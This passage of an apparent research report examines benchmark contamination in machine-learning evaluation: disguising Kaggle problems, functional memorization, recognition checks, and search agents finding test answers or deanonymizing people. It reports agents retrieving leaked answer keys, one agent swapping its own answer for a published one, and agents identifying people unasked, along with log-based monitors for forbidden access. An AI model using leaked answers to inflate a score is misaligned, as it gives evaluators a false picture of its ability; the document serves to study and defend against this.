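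These scores measure how closely the model's answer resembles a reference text, and the comparison again depends on renaming. But the same kind of renaming had little effect on scores in the other experiments, so lost meaning is a less likely explanation. When StarCoder had seen Java code together with its description, it scored 47.9 on the original and 40.4 on the renamed copy. When it had seen only the code, it scored 36.7 and 36.1. The renaming was heavier in the first case, changing about 23% of the code rather than 16%, which weakens the comparison.

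The team also trained two much smaller models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with and without the test material, which made renaming unnecessary. GPT-2 did better when its training data included inputs and outputs together, but this benefit disappeared after further training on many other examples of the task. All four models are old and small by current standards, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

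If it does hold, public Kaggle notebooks are the documents most likely to raise a score, since they often describe the problem and solve it on the same page. A page that contains only the dataset, or a program with no indication of its purpose, should help much less.

### Remembering what code does

Rewriting the code an agent sees won't stop the agent from producing a remembered solution in a new form. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorization, meaning that a model can reproduce what a piece of code does without reproducing its text.

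To find such cases, they compared versions of the same model from before and after a stage of training. They gave both versions the first line of a function from that stage's training data, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and asked them to write the rest. They counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- the later version's code gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs
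- its text differed substantially from the original (a score below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures the overlap in short sequences of words)
- the earlier version's code did not give the same results.

The last condition excludes functions that any competent programmer would write in much the same way.

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for certain cities. The later version of the model wrote a function with the same logic but organized differently. Its results matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the function written by the earlier version matched on none.

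Such cases made up 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions for OLMo-3-32B, depending on the source and language of the code, and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models. Near-copies of the text were about as common or less common. Comparing texts would have missed 92% of the functions whose behavior OLMo-3-32B reproduced. MLE-bench's plagiarism check ignores variable names, so it can catch a renamed copy, but it could easily miss a solution that a model has reorganized this thoroughly.

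The percentages are low partly because Meeus and colleagues selected functions with distinctive logic, such as a company's own rules, which a model would be unlikely to produce without having seen them. This strengthens the evidence of memorization, although the extra training might also have made the later version better at programming. Kaggle solutions are often less distinctive. A model that fills in missing ages with the average may be reproducing a notebook from its training data or just using a common technique, and this method could not easily distinguish the two.

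The study also suggests why popular problems may be especially vulnerable. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behavior but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the training data that did much the same thing with different code, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A Kaggle competition can easily produce more than 83 notebooks that apply the same method in slightly different code. A model trained on them might learn the method better than it would from 83 exact copies of one notebook.

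Meeus and colleagues did not test whether the model could still reproduce a renamed function. A function's first line includes its name and usually the names of its inputs, so renaming might remove the cue that triggers recall. But a model trained on the same logic under 83 different sets of names may be able to reproduce it without any particular set.

### Machine learning repositories

The bug-fixing and security experiments used ordinary software, so their percentages do not apply directly to research code. A machine learning repository also contains many clues besides names, and the table shows which ones may remain after a tester renames everything the project defines.

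| What remains | Example | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the number, type and size of layers) | 12 layers, each 768 numbers wide, with 12 attention heads | The smaller version of BERT or GPT-2, two well-known language models |
| Hyperparameters (settings that control training) | 4,000 warm-up steps and a value of 0.98 in the Adam optimizer | The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models |
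| Constants in data preparation | 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 | Average colors in ImageNet, a famous collection of pictures |
| File layout | One short file for the model, one for training and one for generating text | A popular teaching project such as nanoGPT |
| Log and error messages | "epoch 3: validation perplexity 29.4" | The type of task, and sometimes the exact script |
| Required libraries | A PyTorch version from 2020 | The approximate date of the project |

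Some of these clues are easy to remove. A tester can merge or split files and rewrite log messages, as long as the grading program doesn't read them. Required libraries are harder to change, because old code may not run with new versions.

Changing the architecture or hyperparameters changes what the program does. A model with a width of 800 instead of 768 may learn faster or slower, so published results for the original no longer apply. A tester could keep the width at 768 and hide the number by writing it as 700 + 68 or having a function calculate it. This might work if the model being tested only reads the code, but an agent can run the program and print the size of every layer.

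## Testing whether the model still recognizes the problem

A disguised problem can still contain clues to the original, such as layer sizes, but a particular model may not notice them. The tester can't tell from the task score whether the model identified the original, so they need a separate test for this, called a recognition check.

### Six methods

The table shows how each method would work on the Titanic dataset disguised as a factory fire.

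| Method | What the tester does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the source | Shows the disguised table and asks which public dataset it comes from | The model may decline to guess, or answer differently if the question changes |
| Search for names | Looks for "Titanic" in everything the model wrote while working | Misses a model that doesn't mention the source, and counts mentions made for other reasons |
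| Look for restated findings | Looks for known results that the model has not yet had a chance to discover, such as that women escaped more often | A well-informed model may guess the finding |
| Ask for missing facts | Asks what name stood in the first row before the disguise | The model may recognize the dataset but not remember the fact |
| Offer candidates | Lists four public datasets and asks which is the source | The list is a hint, and general clues may be enough to choose |
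| Measure token probabilities | Calculates how likely the model is to complete "This dataset is known as" with "Titanic" | Many developers don't release the probabilities, and a confident guess looks like knowledge |

A recognition check has to start from the disguised version of the problem. The related tests in earlier sections instead measure what a model remembers about material in its original form. Bordt and colleagues' completion tests and the Reveree team's request for hidden flags require the model to supply missing facts, and MLE-bench's familiarity measure uses token probabilities.

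*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses token probabilities to measure how strongly a model recalls a share price movement. The model gets only a company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and a date, and must recall whether the price rose or fell, or answer "unknown". In one example from July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A model with only a vague memory might give 0.6, but a tester who saw just the answer would see "up" in both cases. For a disguised problem, a tester could compare the probability of the true source's name with those of other plausible names.

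The test prompt should not reveal the problem's source. In a memorization test in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation*, the model Qwen2.5-32B could not restore the column names of the Adult dataset, but it named the dataset and described its uses. The test log contains the file name "adult.csv". If the prompt also contained it, the model could have identified the dataset from the file name.

### A health dataset and a jobs dataset

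In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) disguised two published datasets and then checked whether models still recognized them. They mainly wanted to know whether a model that writes a prediction program chooses the right quantity to predict. For example, a health system may want to know which patients would cost the most without extra care. Some past patients received extra care, which may have changed their later costs, so a program trained on everyone's records may give the wrong answer. One solution is to train only on patients who did not receive extra care.

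The health data came from a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues about a widely used algorithm that treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The jobs data came from Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a training program called National Supported Work, which economists have reanalyzed for decades. Zhang and Coston made these changes:

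| Change | Health data | Jobs data |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Renamed all columns and turned race into a neutral demographic category | Renamed the columns |
| Setting | Described a fictional Australian health network | None listed |
| Rows | Kept 85% | Removed 200 people from the study's control group |
| Numbers | Added about 5% random noise to costs | Added about 5% random noise to earnings, replaced ages with four age bands, and flipped 3% of yes-or-no demographic values |
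| Columns removed | One age band and an indicator of kidney failure | Earnings in 1974 |
| Columns added | None | A random "distance" from 1 to 45 |

Each prompt contained a description of the task, an explanation of the columns and ten sample rows. The models wrote code and an explanation, but Zhang and Coston did not run the code. The models never saw the whole table, so removing 15% of the patients can have hidden very little. The new names and the fictional setting must have provided most of the disguise.

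Before the main experiment, Zhang and Coston read responses from several models in full. They recorded whether each response named the source and whether it repeated a finding of the original study. For the health data, this finding was that costs reflect past differences in access to care. For five newer models that became available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, they searched the responses from the main experiment for names such as "Obermeyer" and "LaLonde", but did not look for repeated findings.

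| Models | Health: named source | Health: repeated finding | Jobs: named source | Jobs: repeated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 3 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 90, with the two models below | 0 of 90, with the two models below |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | See above | See above |
| Five newer models | 276 of 1,050 (26.3%) | Not checked | 17 of 1,050 (1.6%) | Not checked |

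The newer models clearly still associated the disguised task with Obermeyer's paper, but it is less clear that they recognized the data. Zhang and Coston point out that a match may just be a citation of a related study. In the health task, an analyst who has to choose patients for extra care by predicting their costs should warn that cost is a poor measure of need, and Obermeyer's paper is an obvious reference for that warning. A model might therefore cite it even if the data had never been published.

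Zhang and Coston's third setting could have served as a control to separate these explanations. It used child-welfare records that they had generated themselves, so the models could not have seen the data, but they could have read about the real screening system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that inspired it. Counting the responses that cited research on that system would have shown how often models cite related work without recognizing any data. However, Zhang and Coston report name searches only for the two published datasets. They also give no rates for the undisguised versions, so we can't tell how much the disguise reduced recognition.

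The low rates for the earlier models do not show that recognition has since risen. The two checks used different methods, although this probably doesn't explain the whole increase in naming, because a careful reader would notice any name that a search finds. The newer models may recognize more, or they may just write longer explanations with more references. Some of the samples were also small. When a model names the source in none of n responses, the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level is

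1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For GPT-5.6 Sol's 30 health responses, that is about 10%.

Counting only names can also miss many signs of recognition. GPT-5.6 Sol never named the health study but repeated its finding four times. Opus repeated the finding in six responses but named the study in only two, so a search for names would miss at least four of the six. But the finding is well known in health research, and a model could state it without connecting it to these records.

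The newer models named the health source 16 times as often as the jobs source, and we can only guess why. The warning about cost provides a reason to mention Obermeyer, while writing a program to predict earnings provides no similar reason to mention LaLonde. The jobs data was also more heavily disguised, with a false column added and exact ages removed. And because job-training programs are often studied, the description may have pointed less strongly to one study.

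### Silent recognition

A model that recognizes a problem without saying so isn't necessarily being deceptive, because a request for code may not call for discussing where the data came from.

In Zhang and Coston's main results, when the prompt gave no methodological guidance, the five newer models used an appropriate method in 78% of responses on the jobs data, 23% on child welfare and 2% on the health data. They rarely named the source of the jobs data, where they did best. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen the large literature on that dataset, which deals with this kind of problem. If so, the name search flagged almost no responses on the dataset where prior exposure helped most, and many where it apparently didn't help.

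There are other explanations. A model might have learned how to analyze job-training programs in general without recognizing this one. The health task may also have made the right method less obvious, because fewer than 1% of the patients had received extra care. If the ten sample rows were typical, they probably included none of these patients, so a model might not have realized that the extra-care column mattered. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that they can't determine how much familiarity influenced the results.

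To detect silent recognition, a tester needs to look for behavior that the disguised data can't explain. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's hidden-class test, a model that correctly supplies a label missing from its examples has either guessed or remembered it. A tester could check for a remembered recipe in a similar way, by removing the titles from the names in a copy of the disguised Titanic table. If an agent immediately writes code to extract "Mr." and "Mrs.", it must have got the idea from somewhere other than the table. The tester should use this copy only for the recognition check, because removing the titles changes the task.

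Direct questions have another weakness, which is that a model can decline to answer even when it could answer correctly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past rates of US economic growth but told it not to use information from after 2010. When this instruction was in both the user's message and the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, GPT-4o declined for one quarter and correctly said whether growth was above or below 2.5% for 98% of the others.

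GPT-4o had memorized the same information in both cases, so its refusals depended on the wording of the prompt. Similarly, a model that answers "I don't know" in a recognition check may still have memorized the source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that evidence of memorization gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorized.

### Finding the company behind masked text

Finance researchers have run many recognition checks because they often test models on old news. A model that appears to predict a share price may have memorized it. To guard against this, researchers usually mask the text by removing the names of companies, people and places, and sometimes the numbers and dates.

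GPT-4o could often undo the masking. In one example, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it a masked transcript of an earnings call, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. The excerpt mentioned delayed production, a large order of new products, retail design centers and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

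Across all calls from 2006 to September 2023, the model named 66% of large companies, 41% of medium-sized ones and 31% of small ones. It identified Apple and Microsoft every time, but gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls and only 1% of Microsoft's. Recognition can therefore be partial. A model might realize that a table contains bike rentals from a Kaggle competition without knowing which competition, and therefore which solution won.

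A model can also recognize the subject of a text it has never seen. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used earnings calls that took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. After a conventional program replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini still identified 67% of the companies. It can't have memorized these calls, so it must have inferred the companies from what it knew about their business. Recognition alone therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on the problem or its solutions.

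Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger procedure that includes a recognition check:

1. A language model replaces identifying details with placeholders.
2. A second model tries to identify the company and date. The text fails if the guessed name closely resembles the real one or the guessed date is within seven days of the real date.
3. If the text fails, a model paraphrases it to remove distinctive expressions.
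4. The check runs again. If the text still fails, the whole process starts over with stricter instructions, for up to three rounds.

GPT-4o-mini then identified only 9% of the companies. The same procedure could help with a Kaggle statement, but the figure is low partly because Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to produce the masked text. If a text is revised until one model fails to recognize it, another model may still succeed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked text in the same general way, and GPT-4o, a larger model, still named between 31% and 66% of companies. Their calls took place before the end of its training data, so the model's size may not be the only reason. Even so, a tester should run the final check with the strongest model available, not the one that helped make the disguise.

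More thorough masking did not necessarily make predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues used the texts to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings, the two masked versions worked about equally well, and both worked less well than the original. The simpler masking had removed useful information but left two-thirds of the companies recognizable.

Some disguises hold up much better. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests models as stock traders, had ten leading models try to identify the company and date behind 200 disguised samples of stock data. Allowed to list five companies per sample, the best model included the right one only 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. These rates were close to random guessing. The paper treats this as confirmation that the disguise cuts models off from their memory. That is a little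 too strong, since the test covered only whether models could state the company and date. But it is better evidence than a lack of names in ordinary responses, because the models were trying to find the source.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

A recognition rate is informative only when compared with how often a guess would be right. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o single masked headlines, which contain few clues. When the headline was about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time. They compare this with 1.4% for choosing a company at random, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. Most of GPT-4o's apparent success could therefore have come from guessing famous companies.

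Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, designed a check that makes such guesses less useful. They studied models that return probabilities for fixed answers and can't write text, so the models can't be asked to name a company. They showed each model 400 pieces of masked company news and, for each one, four possible companies from the same industry and of similar size. If they had drawn the three wrong answers at random, a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would have been right 36% of the time. Choosing companies with similar news activity reduced this to 28%.

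The commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, while an open model called Laya managed 32%, within the margin of error of guessing. To estimate how many companies a model recognized, suppose that it recognizes a share k of them and guesses the rest with accuracy b. Its total accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (a − b)/(1 − b).

For the best commercial model, this gives (0.74 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 64%. The true share is probably lower, because a model that knows what each company sells can match a story about new stores to the only retailer on the list, even though it might never have thought of that retailer without the list.

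### Recognizing a problem and remembering its solution

A model that recognizes the source may remember nothing useful about it. Dehkordi and colleagues found that telling the best commercial model the companies' names did not improve its predictions. They treat this as a sign that its results did not come from memory, though not as a test of memorization. This is weak evidence, because a model that had already recognized most of the companies would gain little from being given their names.

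A more direct test is to give the model only identifying details. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, gave the exact ticker for 66% of the masked earnings call transcripts. Efe and colleagues then asked it to predict which companies would issue corrections. With the full masked transcript, it ranked a company that later issued a correction above a comparable one that didn't 66.5% of the time. With only the company's name and the date of the call, it did so 65.1% of the time.

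So the model hardly needed the transcript for its prediction. It may have memorized which companies had issued corrections, since its developers released it after those events. But a simple statistical program that used public facts, such as the companies' size and losses, also scored 65.1%, so the model may only have associated the name with similar facts. In either case, the transcript score is weak evidence of how well the model reads transcripts. Efe and colleagues recommend reporting both how often a model recognizes the company and how well it predicts from the name alone.

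Recognizing a problem can also lower a model's score. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 did better on old headlines when it couldn't see the company names. The paper attributes this to a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the news. Something similar could happen with a Kaggle problem if an agent recognized it and copied a popular but mediocre notebook.

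### A check that a tester could run

The missing controls in Zhang and Coston's experiment suggest how to design a better one. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. **Prepare three versions.** The first is the disguised problem and the second is the undisguised original. The third is a never-published control, a new problem on the same subject that has the same kind of statement and columns. For the health data, this might be unpublished records from another health system, with the same noise and column changes.
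2. **Decide what will count as recognition.** Before seeing any responses, list the names of the source and its authors, findings that the prompt doesn't reveal, and a few facts that are hard to guess. For the jobs data, one such fact is that the original sample had 297 people in the training program. Check that no file name, web address or comment in the prompt reveals the answer.
3. **Run the ordinary task.** Give each version to the solver many times and save everything it writes, including its code and any visible reasoning. Search for the names, then have someone who doesn't know which version each response came from read a sample for findings and unexplained steps.
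4. **Ask directly in a new conversation.** Show the model the same material and ask for its five best guesses at the source, even if it is unsure. Asking during the task might prompt the model to recognize a problem that it would otherwise have treated as new.
5. **Ask for missing facts and offer candidates.** Choose wrong answers that are about as famous as the true source and fit the description about as well. Vary the wording of the questions, since one version may produce a refusal.
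6. **Test the name alone.** Give the model only the name of the original and ask for the best method. This shows whether recognition would have given it anything useful.

The controls are essential for interpreting the results:

| Undisguised original | Disguised version | Never-published control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often names the source | Often names the source | Rarely names it | The disguise failed |
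| Often | Rarely | Rarely | The disguise hid the source from this check, though silent recognition is still possible |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The model doesn't know the original, or the check is too weak |
| Often | Often | Often | The subject alone brings the source to mind, so naming is a poor sign of recognition |

In the last case, a tester can still compare the rates. If models cited Obermeyer in 26% of responses to the disguised health data and in 20% of responses to unpublished records from another health system, only the 6-point difference would suggest that they had recognized the data. With 1,050 responses to each version, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.8 points if the responses were independent, so the difference would probably be real. With 30 responses to each, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the tester could conclude almost nothing.

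## When the model can search the web

A model that can't recognize a disguised problem from memory may still find the source online. It can search for a distinctive phrase from the task statement, an unusual statistic or a sample row. For the Titanic problem disguised as a factory fire, the sizes of the two tables (891 and 418 rows) might be enough, because Titanic tutorials often mention both numbers.

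The model can also check its guesses by downloading a candidate public dataset and comparing its number of columns, share of positive labels and correlations with those of the tester's table. It can therefore guess wrong several times and still find the right dataset.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports an experiment that used the first 150 characters of each of 513 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as web queries. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five results contained both much of the question's wording and the correct answer. Paraphrasing the question would make such a match less likely, but the model could still search for its subject or its numbers.

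### Tracing anonymous records to people

The closest measurements come from privacy research, where the disguised material is a record about a person. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. In 125 of them, scientists described a recent research project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to trace these 125 interviews using ordinary language models with web search.

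The models found 24 interviews that mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. They were equally confident about a seventh match, but Li rejected it after comparing the interview with the publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which identified the scientist because a thesis has only one author.

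The six matches are a quarter of the 24 interviews but only 5% of all 125. The higher figure is more relevant to disguised Kaggle problems, because their sources are certainly online. The matches were based on combinations of methods, results, timelines and team members. The scientists often described these in different words from the publication, so paraphrasing alone would probably not have protected them.

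In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited two older releases of supposedly anonymous data, including the film ratings that Netflix published for its prediction contest. The agents had no web access in the Netflix experiment, so it tested only how well they could check candidates. They received the rating histories of 1,000 users and a few ratings from one of them, and had to find that user. To make this harder, the researchers changed about half of those few ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days.

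Given eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 99.0% of the time, about as often as a program designed for the task. Given only two, it succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the program, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 averaged 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. Narayanan and colleagues had to write their own matching program to identify Flickr accounts in 2011, whereas these agents needed only general instructions in plain language.

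The other release was a collection of search histories from the internet company AOL. Ko and colleagues gave 40 of these histories to a Gemini agent that could search the web, and it produced ten identities that they could confirm from public evidence. This rate can't be generalized to all AOL users, because they had picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. In one set of 20 artificial cases, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16, although the task called only for ordinary analysis. A system prompt about privacy could suppress this behavior, but it also made the agents worse at the task. Telling an agent not to look for a dataset's source might also make it perform worse.

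None of these experiments involved a disguised machine learning problem. A dataset should be easier to trace than a person in one respect, because its owner usually publishes it on a well-known site so that others can find it. With thousands of rows to compare, checking a candidate dataset can also be nearly conclusive. But search engines handle words better than columns of numbers, and a table with columns X1, X2 and X3 has few words to search for. We can therefore learn more about task statements from the interview results, and more about data from the Netflix results.

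### What stronger rewriting costs

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether rewriting the interviews could hide who the interviewees were. They started with 53 interviews for which an agent had already identified the interviewee or a small group that included them. They rewrote each interview in several ways, then had three models with web search try to identify the interviewee again.

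They also measured how much useful information remained. Each unit of information paired a fact about the interviewee's background with something the person said, and a language model judged whether a reader could still recover both. The ranges in the table cover the three models that tried to identify people and, for AURA, three versions of the method.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
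|---|---|---|
| Replace names and other explicit identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Rewrite once, with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewrite once, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Rewrite repeatedly to hide eight attributes, such as age and occupation | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Replace words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
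| Replace words at random, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA does well because it begins with a model that searches the web to find which details in the text could identify the person. It then rewrites those details and leaves most of the text alone. A tester could do the same with a disguised task statement by having a search agent try to find the source, then changing whatever details the agent used. As with any recognition check, a stronger model might still find the source later.

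Losing information could do more harm to a machine learning problem than to an interview. An interview that has lost a quarter of its information may still be useful to a researcher, but a task statement is useless without the scoring rule. On the other hand, much of what identifies a Kaggle competition, such as the organizer's story, isn't needed to solve it. The table doesn't show the net effect of these two differences.

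### Finding test answers during the test

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measures more directly what happens when a model looks up an undisguised test. Its title refers to cases in which a search returns clues to an answer in material derived from the test. Choosing a model whose training data ends before the test was published does not prevent this, because the model finds the material while taking the test.

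The team ran three search agents from Perplexity on public benchmarks, including the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of those questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test with answers from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. One agent replaced its own answer with the published one. When the team blocked Hugging Face and reran the agents on the affected questions from these benchmarks, accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

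This is good evidence that the copies helped, because the comparison uses the same questions with and without the site. But the effect on the total score is small. If accuracy drops 15 percentage points on 3% of questions, the overall score falls by about half a point. Other websites may have added more to the score. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also fell when the team restricted searches to pages from before the benchmark's release.

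Older tests seem to be more exposed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. The agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (about 24%) from Indian medical entrance exams. It got about 95% of these right, compared with 90% of the questions for which no benchmark-related page appeared in its searches.

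For another 115 questions, the agent found the question or its source but not the answer, and its accuracy was only 62%. Finding the source apparently helped little by itself. These questions may also have been harder, leading the agent to search for longer, so the result doesn't show that finding the source lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from 149 biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those whose searches returned nothing related to the benchmark. But those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. By the team's count, the agent found the answers to only three of the 149, so copying them could have added at most two percentage points.

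A model that often finds the answers online may not score much higher as a result. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

AI developers have had to correct their own results for similar reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes corrections to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. In March 2026, an improved check flagged 11 more "unintended solutions" in a version of the test that used several agents. After Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those problems again, Opus still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved five of its 11 flagged problems.

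Together, the two models solved 13 of the 22 problems without the leaks. Rerunning a problem, as long as the leak is really gone, is therefore fairer than marking the leaked answer wrong, which underestimates the model, or accepting it, which overestimates the model.

The effects could be much larger for a Kaggle problem, because a single notebook may contain a complete solution to the competition, while an answer to an exam question helps with only that question. A winner's forum post could also give the agent the method, even if it never saw any code.

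### Restricting access and reading the logs

Cutting off the internet is the most reliable protection against search, and it makes a disguise easier to maintain because the agent can't check its guesses about the original problem online. Chan and colleagues designed MLE-bench to run offline. They forbid agents to view solutions on the web and ask anyone reporting a score to state whether the agent had internet access. The tester has to supply any software or pretrained models that the agent would otherwise download. Working offline also removes a normal part of research, so the result is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform with web access.

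Blocking particular websites is less disruptive but leaves copies elsewhere. For a Kaggle competition, a tester might block Kaggle but miss a copy of a solution notebook on GitHub or a personal blog. Allowing only trusted sources can fail when those sources contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the 100 licensing exam questions. But on a benchmark made from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78%.

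Date filters are meant to exclude pages that appeared after a certain day. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that search engines' filters are not enough for credible tests on past events. They recommend stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web from a known date. Even a perfect filter would work poorly for old Kaggle problems. To exclude every Titanic notebook, a tester would have to limit the agent to pages from before the competition opened in 2012, which would also exclude more than a decade of progress in machine learning.

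The tester can read the log afterward, whatever access the agent has. MLE-bench includes a tool that uses a language model to look for predictions written by hand, help from another language model, and attempts to reach forbidden resources. When Chan and colleagues ran it on medal-winning submissions, it flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's for predictions written by hand. People reviewed the flagged submissions and found that every flag was a false positive. Anthropic's original check, by contrast, missed cases that its improved check found.

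Testers can also use search logs to detect recognition. If the task describes a factory fire and the agent searches for "Titanic survival notebook", it has evidently recognized the original problem, even if its final report never mentions the ship. This check requires the actual queries, but Wang and colleagues point out that commercial research agents usually provide only a summary and a list of sources. Even with the queries, testers can't trace an idea that the agent remembered without searching.

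### Why code comparison misses a borrowed recipe

MLE-bench's last safeguard disqualifies a submission that is more than 60% similar to a top public notebook. Dolos, the tool that measures similarity, converts each program into a series of tokens, finds sequences of 23 tokens that occur in both, and calculates the fraction the programs share. None of the medal-winning submissions that Chan and colleagues checked exceeded the 60% threshold.

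Even with variable names ignored, the same recipe can produce very different code. Here are two ways to extract the titles from the Titanic passengers' names:

```python
data["Title"] = data["Name"].str.extract(r" ([A-Za-z]+)\.")

titles = [n.split(",")[1].split(".")[0].strip() for n in names]
```

Two pieces of code can both turn "Braund, Mr. Owen Harris" into "Mr", one by searching for a pattern and the other by cutting the name at the punctuation. They would add almost nothing to the similarity score. Even when two programs follow the same steps, one structural difference in every 23 tokens leaves no matching sequence. If an agent reads a description of the method and writes its own program, that program will usually differ more than that.

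Copied code can also go undetected if the agent adds enough of its own. Suppose it puts an entire 100-line notebook into a 400-line program. Counting both files, 200 of the 500 lines match, which gives a similarity of roughly 40%. A lower threshold would catch this, but it would also flag more programs that only load data and train a standard model in the usual way.

A tester would have to compare the methods themselves to detect a copied recipe, and even a match would not prove that the agent had copied it.

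## What a change in score after a disguise shows

Suppose an agent correctly predicts the fate of 84% of the Titanic's test passengers, but only 78% when the same people are presented as workers in a burning factory. The agent may have lost those six percentage points because it could no longer rely on its memory of the Titanic problem, but other things could have caused the same drop.

A score may drop after a disguise for several reasons. The agent may no longer be able to recall a known solution, such as extracting titles from passengers' names in the Titanic problem. It may also have lost ordinary knowledge that it was entitled to use. Anyone who knows that women and children had priority in the lifeboats can guess which columns matter, but a version about a factory fire gives no such hint. The new statement may also be harder to follow, or the tester may have broken the task, for example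 by inventing surnames that relatives no longer share.

An unchanged score is just as ambiguous. The agent may never have relied on memory, or it may have recognized the Titanic data despite the disguise and used the solution it remembered, which is why the tester needs a recognition check. The disguised version may also have stated the problem more clearly, which could offset the loss of remembered solutions. Or the test may have been too small to show a drop in score.

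The tester can at least work out how small a loss the test could have shown. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses a standard formula:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real. For MLE-bench's reworded statements, the standard error of the difference was about 1.2 points, so the result is 3.3 points, almost two-fifths of GPT-4o's medal rate. A report of "no change" is of little use unless it also gives this number.

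### Comparing seen and unseen problems

To separate memory from the other explanations, the tester can apply the same disguise to problems that the model has not seen. This gives four scores, for seen and unseen problems in their original and disguised forms. The estimate is

(disguised − original, seen problems) − (disguised − original, unseen problems).

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It is the negative of the excess loss from the section on code, so a negative number suggests that memory raised the original score.

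All four scores come from Bordt and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4. The table shows average accuracy in percent and uses their "task" format, which slightly changes the numbers in the data and rewords the column names.

| Datasets | Original | Task format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five well-known datasets | 89.20 | 82.80 | −6.40 |
| Four newer or restricted datasets | 69.00 | 70.25 | +1.25 |

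The estimate is −6.40 − 1.25, or −7.65, so memory apparently added between 7 and 8 points to accuracy. If the errors that Bordt and colleagues report for each accuracy are independent, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 points. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which rows they tested.

The estimate of 7.65 points isn't a good forecast for other famous datasets. The loss was 1 point on Diabetes and 16 on Titanic, and leaving out Titanic reduces the estimate to 5.25. Given how much the nine datasets differ, the average effect for datasets of this kind could be anywhere from about zero to 15 points.

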